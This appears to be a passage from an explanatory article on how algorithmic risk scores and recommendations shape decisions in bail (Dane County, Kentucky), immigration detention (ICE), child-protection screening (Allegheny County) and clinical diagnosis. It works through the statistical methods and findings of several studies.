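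Both kinds of error fell in this example, so the printout helped whatever the value of ℓ. Suppose instead that the printout makes the judge more lenient, and that in the shown arm 170 people are released and rearrested while 600 are released and not rearrested, as before. False negatives rise by 10, while false positives still fall by 20. This is an improvement if the two errors count equally, but it is worse overall if a new crime is three times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail, because avoiding 20 bails then makes up for fewer than seven of the 10 additional crimes. The two changes cancel out when ℓ is 0.5. A trial can estimate how much each kind of error changes, but a county has to choose ℓ itself.

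We can apply the same subtraction to the real counts that Imai and colleagues publish. The table gives changes in percentage points, with both errors counted equally:

| Outcome | False negatives | False positives | All errors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | 3.7 |
| Missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 3.8 |
| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 | 2.6 |

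None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and they don't all go in the same direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the characteristics of each case and also find no significant improvement. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but by the rough calculation in the table, the data for new crimes are compatible with anything from a drop in errors of about nine points to a rise of five or six. The study could have missed an improvement as large as the three points in the worked example.

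They also looked for a rule that would show the printout only when it helps. The best rule they found shows it only when the person has a violence flag and fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime. Compared with never showing the printout, this rule would lower the error rate by about one percentage point.

### What the calculation assumes

The derivation needs three assumptions:

- **Unconfounded assignment.** Whether the judge sees the printout has nothing to do with the person or the case, once the analyst has allowed for recorded characteristics. The case numbers take care of this.
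- **Overlap.** Every kind of case has some chance of landing in either arm. In Dane County the chance was one half.
- **Single-blind assignment.** The printout affects what the arrested person does only by changing the judge's decision.

It also assumes that a printout in one case doesn't affect decisions in other cases, which is why Hanson's guessing matters.

The calculation requires no assumption about how the judge decides. He may act on the defence lawyer's remarks, his impression of the defendant or anything else the researchers never see. This is a great advantage here, because the human's extra information is the main reason for having a human. In the more ambitious 2020 analysis, Imai and colleagues tried to sort people by how they would behave under each possible bail decision. That required assuming that nothing unrecorded influenced both the judge's decision and the person's behaviour.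 They knew the judge heard things they didn't, so they tested how far their results would change if the assumption failed.

The single-blind assumption is the doubtful one. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that it fails if the judge tells the arrested person about the recommendation and this directly affects the person's behaviour. Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner ordinarily mentioned the printout when he announced his decision, with the arrested person in the room. Still, perhaps few defendants became more likely to appear in court because they had heard their score.

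Supervision is a more serious problem. The commissioner chose whom to refer to the county's pretrial office but rarely specified how closely it should supervise them. The office used the level on the printout when the recommendation was shown, and its own judgment when it was hidden. Two people with the same bail decision could therefore receive different supervision.

If better supervision in the shown arm prevented 10 new crimes per 1,000 cases while every bail decision stayed the same, 10 people would move from "released and rearrested" to "released and not rearrested". The formula would give 10 fewer false negatives and, because true negatives rose by 10, 10 fewer false positives. The judge's error rate would seem to fall by two percentage points, though his decisions hadn't changed. Since the trial found no clear improvement, supervision can't have produced a false success, but it could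 have hidden a slight worsening in his decisions.

### What the score would do without the judge

The Dane County trial had no third arm in which the score alone set bail. But the researchers know what the score recommended in every case. Where it agreed with the judge, the two would have made the same errors, so the comparison between them depends only on the cases where they disagreed.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases where the recommendation was hidden from the judge, there are two kinds of disagreement. In 200 cases, the judge granted a signature bond and the score recommended cash bail. The court knows that 70 of these people reoffended and 130 did not. Following the score would have avoided 70 errors and created 130, a net increase of 60.

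In another 90 cases the judge imposed cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows whether these people would have reoffended on a signature bond. Following the score would have avoided 90 errors if none of them would have, and added 90 if all of them would have. The score alone would therefore make between 30 fewer and 150 more errors than the judge. More cases of the same kind would not narrow this range, because their outcomes on a signature bond would also be unknown.

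Two things narrow it. First, if the judge agrees more often when the score recommends a signature bond, he releases those people and the court sees what they do. Second, randomisation makes the people in the two arms comparable, so the analyst can use whichever arm provides more information about them. In Dane County, the judge imposed cash bail against a recommended signature bond in 9.4% of cases where the recommendation was hidden and 7.4% of cases where it was shown.

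Sometimes the range is narrow enough to settle a question. In the invented example, following the score would create 130 unnecessary cash bails and avoid at most 90, so it would increase the total. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise find that following the real score alone would lead to unnecessary cash bail for substantially more people than the judge's decisions did. They find no significant difference in false negatives.

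Whether this makes the score worse than the judge depends again on ℓ. For new crimes, there is evidence that the judge does better when an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. Below that ratio the result is ambiguous, and there is no evidence that the score does better at any ratio tested, from one hundredth to one hundred. Many people would probably put ℓ below 1, because they consider a new crime worse than an unnecessary bail, and for them the trial doesn't settle the question. The evidence against the score is stronger for missed court dates and violent crimes. In the 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that for these outcomes the score alone would make significantly more errors than the judge, even when both kinds of error count equally.

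The same method works for any algorithm that can produce a decision from the recorded facts, including one that did not exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the assessment's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It also would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, in every group they examined. Llama 3 is now an old model, so this result doesn't show how current ones would perform. The judge also had an advantage, because Llama 3 did not see the police account or the lawyers' arguments. A newer model with the same inputs would lack that information too.

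### Correct decisions that prevent nothing

The definition of a correct decision doesn't account for what the person would do after cash bail. Some people pay the bail and go home, and in the counts that Imai and colleagues give, 110 of the 481 people with cash bail committed a new crime. Most of them would probably also have done so on a signature bond, and in those cases the analysis counts the judge's decision as correct even though the bail didn't prevent the crime.

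The trial's final results suggest that this is common. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of the people in the trial would misbehave on one type of bail but not on a stricter one. The other 95% would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided. The estimate is uncertain, but it offers one explanation for why the trial found no clear benefit from showing the printout. After two years, 28% of people in the shown cases and 27% in the hidden ones had committed a new crime. The printout also did not significantly change violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or the measures of racial fairness.

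The other explanation they propose is that the assessment didn't classify risk well in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores, so a judge has little reason to expect better decisions from moving towards the assessment's advice.

A comparison of crime rates can't distinguish between these explanations. If bail has almost no effect on behaviour, the two arms will have the same crime rate even if the printout makes the judge much better at telling who will reoffend. The error-rate calculation would detect that improvement, but the 2025 paper applies it only to the interim data, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The summary of the final results compares outcomes instead of error rates.

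Nearly all of the evidence also comes from Hanson's decisions. A commissioner who trusted the recommendation more might have followed it more often, and one who knew less about local defendants might have gained more from the printout. The trial can't separate the tool's contribution to the 5.6-point effect from Hanson's.

Hanson was sure that the assessment improved his decisions and called it the best tool he had. In December 2019 one of the researchers asked what he would say if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail. "I'd be astonished," he replied. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from 3 January 2020, seven months before the first results appeared, county staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody.

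## Kentucky bail and US immigration detention: changing the recommendation itself

Most studies of these tools, including the Dane County trial, measure the combined effect of predictions and advice, because agencies usually introduce both at once. The recommendation effect is the difference that explicit advice makes when the prediction stays the same. A Kentucky law made it possible to measure this effect by changing the advice but not the score.

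Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes four settings, from least to most reliant on an algorithm:

- **No algorithm.** The judge has only the case information.
- **Prediction.** She also hears, for example, "moderate risk".
- **Prediction and recommendation.** She hears "moderate risk" and that she should not require money for release.
- **Binding rule.** The algorithm's output settles the matter and nobody has discretion.

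Research on whether algorithms could outperform judges compares decisions made without an algorithm to decisions made under a binding rule. Research on courts that adopt a tool compares decisions made without an algorithm to decisions made with a prediction, or with both a prediction and a recommendation, as in Dane County. Albright compares decisions made with a prediction alone to decisions made with both.

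### A law that added advice to an existing score

Kentucky judges usually set bail by phone. A pretrial officer interviews the arrested person, calculates a risk score and calls a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge hears the charges and the police account, then decides in a few minutes. She never sees the defendant, and no prosecutor has reviewed the case. She therefore has less soft information than a judge in a courtroom and perhaps more reason to listen to advice.

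The score came from twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total. Suppose a man has a pending case (7 points), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no verified local address (2). His 13 points make him a moderate risk (6 to 13 points). If the officer also can't verify that he has a job or other means of support, he gets a fourteenth point and becomes a high risk. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the points.

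A Kentucky law passed in response to the growth in the state's incarcerated population took effect on 8 June 2011. It made release without money bail the recommendation for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, and set no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk". The method of calculating the score didn't change.

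About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate levels, but before the law, judges had granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14. The legislature asked judges to be far more lenient than they had been, without changing the prediction.

### Two ways to subtract everything else

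A simple comparison of bail before and after June 2011 would include anything else that changed that summer. Albright's first method, difference-in-differences, uses high-risk cases to estimate those other changes:

*effect = change in low- and moderate-risk cases − change in high-risk cases*

If lenient bail had risen by 19 points in the low and moderate cases and by 4 in the high-risk cases, the method would attribute 15 points to the law. It assumes that without the law the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually test this assumption by checking whether the groups moved together before the law. In Kentucky they did, but the check covers less than three months because the state had altered the scoring formula on 18 March.

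The law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This would have removed many of these cases from the low-risk group and changed its bail rate even if every judge had kept making decisions as before. Albright therefore drops offences covered by the new citation rule from the whole period, which leaves more than 130,000 cases.

In these cases, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31% to about 46%, a relative increase of about 50%. So judges still required money in roughly half the cases where the law recommended against it.

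The effect appears at every score from 0 to 13, but its size depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or relative to the baseline. At a score of 0, the rate of lenient bail rose by 14.8 points from a baseline of 60%, a 25% increase. At a score of 13, it rose by 10.1 points from a baseline of 18%, a relative increase more than twice as large.

The second method, difference-in-discontinuities, looks only at the border between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points and one with 14 are nearly the same risk, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation. A gap in lenient bail at the border could therefore reflect the recommendation. It could also reflect the words "moderate" and "high", or the fact that people just above the border were more likely to have a felony conviction (about 60% against 40%). Both of these differences existed before the law, so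 Albright subtracts the earlier gap from the later one:

| Period | Estimated gap in lenient bail at the border | What contributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 points | risk label, felony convictions |
| After the law | 12.7 points | risk label, felony convictions, recommendation |
| Difference | 6.2 points | recommendation |

Judges granted lenient bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%. This applies to marginal cases, whereas the 50% is an average over all low- and moderate-risk cases. The two methods also give somewhat different estimates for the same defendants, since difference-in-differences gives 10.1 points at a score of 13. Neither figure is precise because there are so few cases from before the law.

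### Did the judges already know the risk level?

Both methods assume that judges had the prediction all along. But before the law, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of the phone call, and the law required them to include it. Some of the 6.2 points might therefore come from judges who were hearing "moderate" or "high" for the first time. The court data don't record what anyone said on the calls.

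Albright gets around this by using the border between low and moderate risk, at 5 and 6 points. Defendants on both sides of it received the same recommendation after the law and none before it, so the gap there depends only on the label. It was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after. If judges respond to a label in the same way whenever they hear it, the ratio shows how often they were hearing it before:

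*7.9 ÷ 9.9 = 0.80*

So judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the law introduced the label and the recommendation together, and the analyst has to take the label's share out:

*recommendation effect = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high"*

Nobody can directly observe the label's effect at that border, but it can't be negative if a "high" label only makes judges stricter. It also can't exceed 8.1 points, because 80% of it can't be more than the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. These limits put the recommendation effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which Albright reports as a 30 to 40% increase in lenient bail. The raw figure for marginal cases was already about 40%, so most of the fall from the headline 50% comes from looking at a different group of defendants, and the rest comes from this correction.

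The lower limit is sensitive to the 80% figure. If judges had used the risk level in only half of cases before the law, the same formula would allow a label effect of 13 points and a recommendation effect of about zero. That would require the earlier gap to have been about 5 points, not 7.9. This isn't what Albright estimates, but the range of 4.6 to 6.2 doesn't account for sampling error.

A second check avoids the formula. About 7% of the cases were misdemeanours in which the defendant scored 0, with no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. A judge can see that the risk in such a case is low without an algorithm, so hearing the risk level for the first time should barely affect her decision. Yet lenient bail in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points from a baseline of 66%. This is better evidence than the calculation at the border, because it would hold even if most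 judges had never asked for the risk level.

The Kentucky evidence is about a recommendation written into state law. Judges may have followed it partly because it came from the legislature, so a software vendor who added the same words to a screen might see a smaller effect.

### Beliefs or blame

Albright sets out two explanations of why a recommendation might change a judge's decision. In the first, it matters only because it gives the judge information about the defendant. The Kentucky recommendation followed mechanically from a risk level the judge already had, so under this explanation it added no information and should not have changed her decisions.

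In the second explanation, the recommendation changes what a mistake costs her. Because of selective labels, the public can see a release that goes wrong but not a needless detention. Albright assumes that she weighs the blame she expects from each choice and requires money when

*chance of detention × blame for detaining < chance of misconduct × blame for a release that goes wrong*

Suppose a judge thinks that if she requires money bail, there is a 50% chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, which would bring her 2 units of blame. If she releases him without bail, there is a 15% chance that he misbehaves, which would bring her 10 units. Her expected blame is 1 unit for money bail and 1.5 for release, so she requires money. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and she can point to the recommendation if he misbehaves. If this cuts the blame from 10 units to 6, her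 expected blame for release falls to 0.9 and she releases him, although her view of the defendant hasn't changed.

Bail became more lenient for low- and moderate-risk defendants and did not change for high-risk ones, as this explanation predicts. In *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright suggests that some of the blame for a lenient choice may have shifted to the legislature. In anecdotes from elsewhere, New York judges facing bail reform told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a fatal crime followed a low bail that went against the risk assessment.

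However, the test rejects only a narrow version of the beliefs explanation. "Moderate" is a relative label, and Albright notes that it doesn't come with a probability. A judge who had taken it to mean a one-in-three chance of trouble might reasonably infer from the new law that the chance was lower, in which case the recommendation would have changed her beliefs. This seems unlikely for the misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious, but it could explain part of the effect near the border with high risk.

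### A model of reluctance

McLaughlin and Spiess's model of recommendation-dependent preferences shows how reluctance to depart from advice changes the risk level above which a judge detains people. For bail, let *a* be the loss from detaining someone who would have behaved well and *b* the loss from releasing someone who then misbehaves. A judge without advice minimizes expected loss by releasing anyone whose risk of misbehaving is at most *a ÷ (a + b)*. If the loss from a bad release is three times the loss from a needless detention, this cut-off is 25%.

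The model then adds a personal cost for mistakes made against the advice. A release that goes wrong after the tool recommended detention costs the judge an extra *y*, and a needless detention after it recommended release costs an extra *x*. The table shows how far this moves the cut-off if each extra cost is as large as the original one:

| Recommendation | She releases people whose risk is at most | With a = x = 1 and b = y = 3 |
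|---|---|---|
| None | a ÷ (a + b) | 25% |
| Detain | a ÷ (a + b + y) | 14% |
| Release | (a + x) ÷ (a + x + b) | 40% |

The percentages refer to the judge's estimate of the risk after she has considered everything, including anything she learned from the recommendation. If she estimates a defendant's risk at 20%, she would release him if there were no recommendation but detain him if the tool recommended detention, even if the recommendation didn't change her estimate.

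McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such costs. First, a bad outcome is more likely to lead to an audit, a lawsuit or public anger if the decision went against a recommendation. Second, people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. If the judge treats the recommended decision as her starting point and feels losses from it twice as strongly as gains, the extra costs exactly match those in the table.

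The institutional reason applies better to advice to detain than to advice to release. Kentucky's law recommended only release, and McLaughlin and Spiess themselves observe that a judge who detains someone needlessly may never face scrutiny, so *x* could be close to zero. Albright's version, in which following lenient advice makes a bad release less damaging to the judge, fits Kentucky better. Loss aversion could also explain the judges' behavior there, since it doesn't require anyone else to notice the mistake.

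Another possible explanation is that departing from the recommendation takes effort. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed burden for departing from advice, which applies whether or not the decision-maker turns out to be right. Having to state a reason over the phone is a small burden of this kind. Like blame, it would increase lenient bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants and leave high-risk cases unchanged, so Albright's comparison can't separate the two explanations. A court could try to separate them by requiring a reason in some cases but not in others, while making the same recommendation in both.

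In the main model, reluctance to depart from the recommendation makes decisions worse because the judge sets aside things she knows about the defendant. But McLaughlin and Spiess allow that this reluctance may bring decisions closer to what the recommendation's designer wants when the designer and the judge disagree about how bad each mistake is. Kentucky's legislature evidently thought judges required money too often. Albright's study can't show whether the legislature was right, because it measures bail decisions and not what the defendants did afterwards. It also covers only the first bail decision in each case, which the judge could revise if the defendant hadn't paid within 24 hours.

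### The whole policy, and how it faded

Megan Stevenson studied the law's overall effect in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), before Albright isolated the recommendation's effect. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without having to post money rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessment became mandatory. This is close to what Albright's estimate implies, since a 15-point rise in the 90% of cases with a recommendation would raise the overall share by 13.5 points. Stevenson's figure covers all of the law's changes, including the mandatory risk levels and the new rules on arrests.

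More than half of the increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they can't show how much of the recommendation effect lasted.

Part of the decline came after July 2013, when Kentucky replaced its own score with the Public Safety Assessment, the tool used in Dane County, so the judges may not simply have lost interest. Still, an evaluation that stopped after a few months would have greatly overestimated the law's long-run effect.

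### A tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change to Kentucky's. Its officers decide whether to detain or release people arrested for immigration violations, and since 2012 an automated tool has recommended which to do. Evans and Koulish (2020), the first researchers to obtain the algorithm, argue in *Manipulating Risk* that it ties detention to enforcement policy instead of risk.

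Until June 2017, the tool could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the recommendation to release for everyone. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, uses the suddenness of this change to measure its effect. A new president who wanted more detention had taken office that January, but a gradual hardening of attitudes would reduce releases gradually. A sharp drop when the software changed suggests that the cause was the software or something else ICE did at the same time.

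Releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers could still release people, and the change in the tool didn't make anyone less likely to appear in court. If the advice had no influence, officers would have kept releasing the same people, overriding the tool wherever it now recommended detention. Instead, they followed its detention recommendations only slightly less often than before, so the agreement rate for those recommendations would not have revealed how far releases had fallen.

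Supervisors account for some of this. They became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the tool to order a release. An overruled release ends in detention, so a count of final decisions records agreement with the tool even though the officer disagreed. Being overruled also gives the officer a reason to follow the tool next time. ICE officers who overrode a recommendation had to worry about the supervisor who reviewed the decision, rather than about voters and newspapers as Kentucky judges did. The case resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's example of a decision-maker who follows advice to avoid an audit, although supervisors may also have been acting on the new administration's wishes.

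Albright objects that ICE's predictions changed at the same moment as its recommendations, so Hausman's comparison can't separate their effects. Officers might have detained more people because the tool showed them as riskier, rather than because it had stopped recommending release. On this view, Hausman measured a combined effect, as the Dane County trial did. That is a serious problem for explaining why the officers changed their decisions, but it matters less for finding out whether ICE could change detention by editing its software, which is closer to the question in the article's title.

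The Kentucky law had a larger absolute effect than the ICE change, although the relative changes (a 50% rise in Kentucky and a halving of releases at ICE) were similar in size and Albright calls the two results consistent. The Kentucky law changed about 15 decisions in every 100 low- and moderate-risk cases, while the ICE change affected about 5 in 100, because officers were releasing so few people before the change.

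### Fewer overrides, same decisions

Overrides of the ICE tool's recommendations had reportedly fallen earlier, from about 22% to 7.6%, after the agency changed the algorithm. Officers may have come to trust the tool, or the agency may have moved the recommendations closer to what officers were already doing. The override rate alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

The invented figures below reproduce both rates with 1,000 cases in which every officer makes exactly the same decision under either algorithm:

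| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | 300 | 120 |
| Officer detains anyway | 210 | 48 |
| Tool recommends detention | 700 | 880 |
| Officer releases anyway | 10 | 28 |
| Total overrides | 220 (22%) | 76 (7.6%) |
| People released | 100 | 100 |

The old algorithm recommended release for three times as many people as the officers were willing to release. The new one recommends it for far fewer, so most of the disagreements disappear without anyone changing a decision. The overall override rate falls by about two thirds, even though officers release more people against a detention recommendation, 28 instead of 10.

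An agency can check for this by running both versions of the algorithm on the cases from before the change. If the new version disagrees with only 7.6% of those decisions, which officers made without seeing its recommendations, the change to the algorithm is enough to explain the drop.

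## Allegheny County: whether workers override a score that is wrong

An agency that lets its staff override an algorithm hopes they will do so when the algorithm is wrong. The Kentucky and ICE studies could not test whether staff do this, because nobody knew which recommendations were wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault caused child-protection workers to see many wrong scores, and researchers could later calculate the correct ones.

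### The screener and the score

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report for investigation. The screener has the caller's account and a county database with hundreds of items about the family, such as earlier reports, arrests and foster care placements. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) reports that the county expected screeners to review these records but gave them little guidance on how to use them. Screeners also rarely found out what happened to a family afterwards, so they had few chances to learn from mistakes.

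In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses the database to calculate a score from 1 to 20. For each child in a report, one model estimates the risk that the child will be removed from home and another estimates the risk of a further report. The screener sees only the highest score. If one sibling scores 9 for removal and 15 for a further report, and the other scores 12 and 6, the screener sees 15.

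If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool also flags the case as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the screener can still reject the case with a supervisor's approval, so the flag is a recommendation and rejecting the case is an override. An unflagged case comes with only a prediction, so a screener who investigates a low-scoring family isn't overriding a recommendation, although the research often calls both decisions overrides.

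### A fault that returned zeros

The tool looked up each family's history when a call came in, but some of these queries wrongly returned zero. The model might therefore score a family with five earlier reports as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores shown to screeners with scores recalculated later. They point out that such faults are common and that the county was unusual in disclosing one.

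In a longer follow-up with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova publish counts for 10,946 reports up to December 2017, which add up as follows:

| Score shown, compared with the recalculated one | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| The same | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Most errors were small, and only about 10% of cases were off by more than five points. Some differences arose because information about a family changed after the call. But the fault had a large effect on the flags. Of the 2,849 cases that should have been flagged, 1,958 (69%) were not, while only 41 cases were wrongly flagged.

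This is a natural experiment, an event that gives similar cases different treatment without a researcher arranging it. It allows two comparisons, which these invented figures illustrate:

| Score shown | Correct score | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 30% |
| 12 | 17 | 60% |
| 17 | 17 | 70% |

In the first two rows, the displayed score is the same but the families differ. The 30-point gap comes from what screeners know beyond the score, and it would be zero if they copied the score. In the last two rows, the families have the same correct score but the displayed score differs. The 10-point gap is the effect of the display, and it would be zero if screeners ignored the score.

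### What the screeners did

The real figures for the first comparison are similar to the invented ones. Among cases with a shown score between 11 and 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues find that workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. The additional investigations seem to have been justified. Investigators, who did not see the score, opened a case for services for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low and 15% of the other families they investigated.

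In the second comparison, workers screened in about the same share of the cases that should have been flagged, whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

That is puzzling, because introducing the tool did seem to change decisions. In the follow-up's data, the screen-in rate rose from 65% to 77% for cases that deserved a flag and fell from 61% to 49% for other cases, even though most of the deserved flags never appeared. Fogliato and colleagues note that many of the cases missing a flag still had fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general. If so, comparing cases with and without a flag would miss part of the tool's influence. Hanson's guesses about the hidden printouts could have caused the same problem in Dane County.

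### Errors that did not fall at random

The follow-up compares cases that should have shown the same score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Screeners were *more* likely to investigate a family whose displayed score was too low than one whose displayed score was correct. The estimated odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 63%.

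The fault probably affected mainly riskier families, since a low score is unlikely to have made anyone more worried. A query that wrongly returns zero can only erase a history that exists, so it could erase more for a family with a long record. Among screened-in cases, those scored too low had nearly three times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. The researchers could also partly predict the errors from case characteristics, which would have been impossible if the errors were random.

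The evidence supports the conclusion that screeners did not copy the score, but it doesn't show that they noticed anything wrong with it. They may have judged these families to be at high risk, as they would have done without a tool. Knowing how workers treated the same kinds of cases before August 2016 would help to settle this, but neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so nobody knows which earlier cases it would have affected.

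The evidence on overrides in the strict sense is much weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that workers screened in 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those with a mistaken flag, and conclude that workers were more likely to override a flag when it was wrong. But the follow-up included only 41 mistaken flags, so the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, which is larger than the 9-point difference between the two rates.

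The follow-up also finds weak evidence that workers sometimes follow mistaken flags. A mistaken flag was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of a screen-in compared with no flag, although this missed the study's strict significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02). Screened-in families with a mistaken flag were also less likely to receive services. Workers may reject wrong flags more often than right ones and still investigate some families only because of a wrong flag.

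Research on automation bias distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false alarm. The Allegheny data provide fairly good evidence that screeners avoided errors of omission, but little evidence about whether they avoided errors of commission.

### What the screeners could have noticed

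A caller might describe something alarming that isn't in any database, which is soft information. The screener could also open the family's records and find the five earlier reports that the tool had counted as zero. Those reports are hard information, and a working tool would already have used them.

The study doesn't show whether screeners relied mostly on the caller's account or on the records. If they relied mostly on the caller's account, they would improve on the score even after the county repaired the software. If they relied mostly on the records, they were doing by hand what the tool should have done, and their advantage would shrink once it worked. Correcting scores from the records is still useful because software breaks, but that is a reason to keep the records open to staff rather than evidence that people have information unavailable to the model.

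De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone hired later might never have learned to read the raw records. The tool showed only a score, without the facts behind it. Showing those facts might have exposed the fault, since a worker could have seen a zero next to a family she knew well. But showing them might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the database.

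### Comparing the county before and after the tool

The fault changed scores in a county that already used the tool. But a county deciding whether to adopt one wants to know how decisions made with the tool compare with those made without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues address this with data from 2010 to 2020, focusing on differences between Black and white children. Like Albright in Kentucky, they use difference-in-differences, comparing the racial gap in screen-in rates before and after the county adopted the tool.

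Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Among reports with the same risk score, which the researchers calculated afterwards, the gap was 6 points. The estimates suggest that the tool reduced the overall gap by 31% and the gap at a given score by 48%. The reduction was concentrated in high-risk cases, where the county made investigation the default.

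The study also follows children into foster care. As a further check, it uses certain allegations that must be investigated under Pennsylvania law whatever the score, because the tool could not have affected screening in those cases. If some other reform had narrowed the racial gap in removals, the gap should have narrowed there too. Subtracting the change in those cases gives a "triple difference". Both methods indicate that the tool cut the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, nearly half its earlier size.

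This design can't show whether anyone recognised a wrong score. It also measures only the tool's effect on the gap between the two groups, so if the tool had raised screen-ins by 10 points for both, the method would show no effect. Randomised trials of similar scores elsewhere can directly measure the change in the overall rate of investigation.

Fogliato and colleagues, by contrast, find no change in the racial gap. In their data, the screen-in rate fell from 68% to 62% for cases involving Black children and from 59% to 53% for the rest, so the gap stayed at nine points. Their data end in 2017 and cover a period when most cases that should have been flagged were not. If the flags produced most of the effect, as its concentration in high-risk cases suggests, a study of that period would find a smaller one. The two studies also select cases differently, so the missing flags are only one possible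 explanation. Two of the three researchers behind the more favourable result disclose that they built the tool under contract with the county. The county did not commission their analysis.

### Arithmetic mistakes in Maryland

Researchers had used accidental errors in advice before. In Maryland, court staff filled in worksheets to calculate the sentence that state guidelines recommended, and sometimes made mistakes. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used these mistakes to study the guidelines' influence. If two similar offenders should have received the same recommendation but an arithmetic error lowered one of them, the recommendation may explain a difference in their sentences.

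For violent offences, judges became more lenient when a mistake made the recommendation too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. This asymmetry did not appear for property and drug offences, which are simpler and more common. The errors weren't entirely random. Staff made fewer on common types of offence, and those who completed more worksheets also made fewer, so a fair comparison has to account for the type of case and who completed the worksheet.

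The mistakes influenced judges but seem to have had little effect on time served, because parole boards counteracted much of the guidelines' remaining influence. A study of judges' decisions alone would have overstated the consequences for offenders.

### Planting errors on purpose

A researcher can avoid the problems of an accidental fault by choosing which advice will be wrong. In a planted-error experiment, participants receive correct advice on some cases and deliberately wrong advice on others, or one group receives only correct advice while another receives a mix. The researcher knows the right answer to every case, so she can see how often people follow wrong advice.

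Dratsch and colleagues did this with mammograms in 2023. As *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting them. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating in these shares of cases:

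| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, but experience made a large difference when they were wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI got right would have missed this difference.

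*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

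| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 22 | 22 | |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

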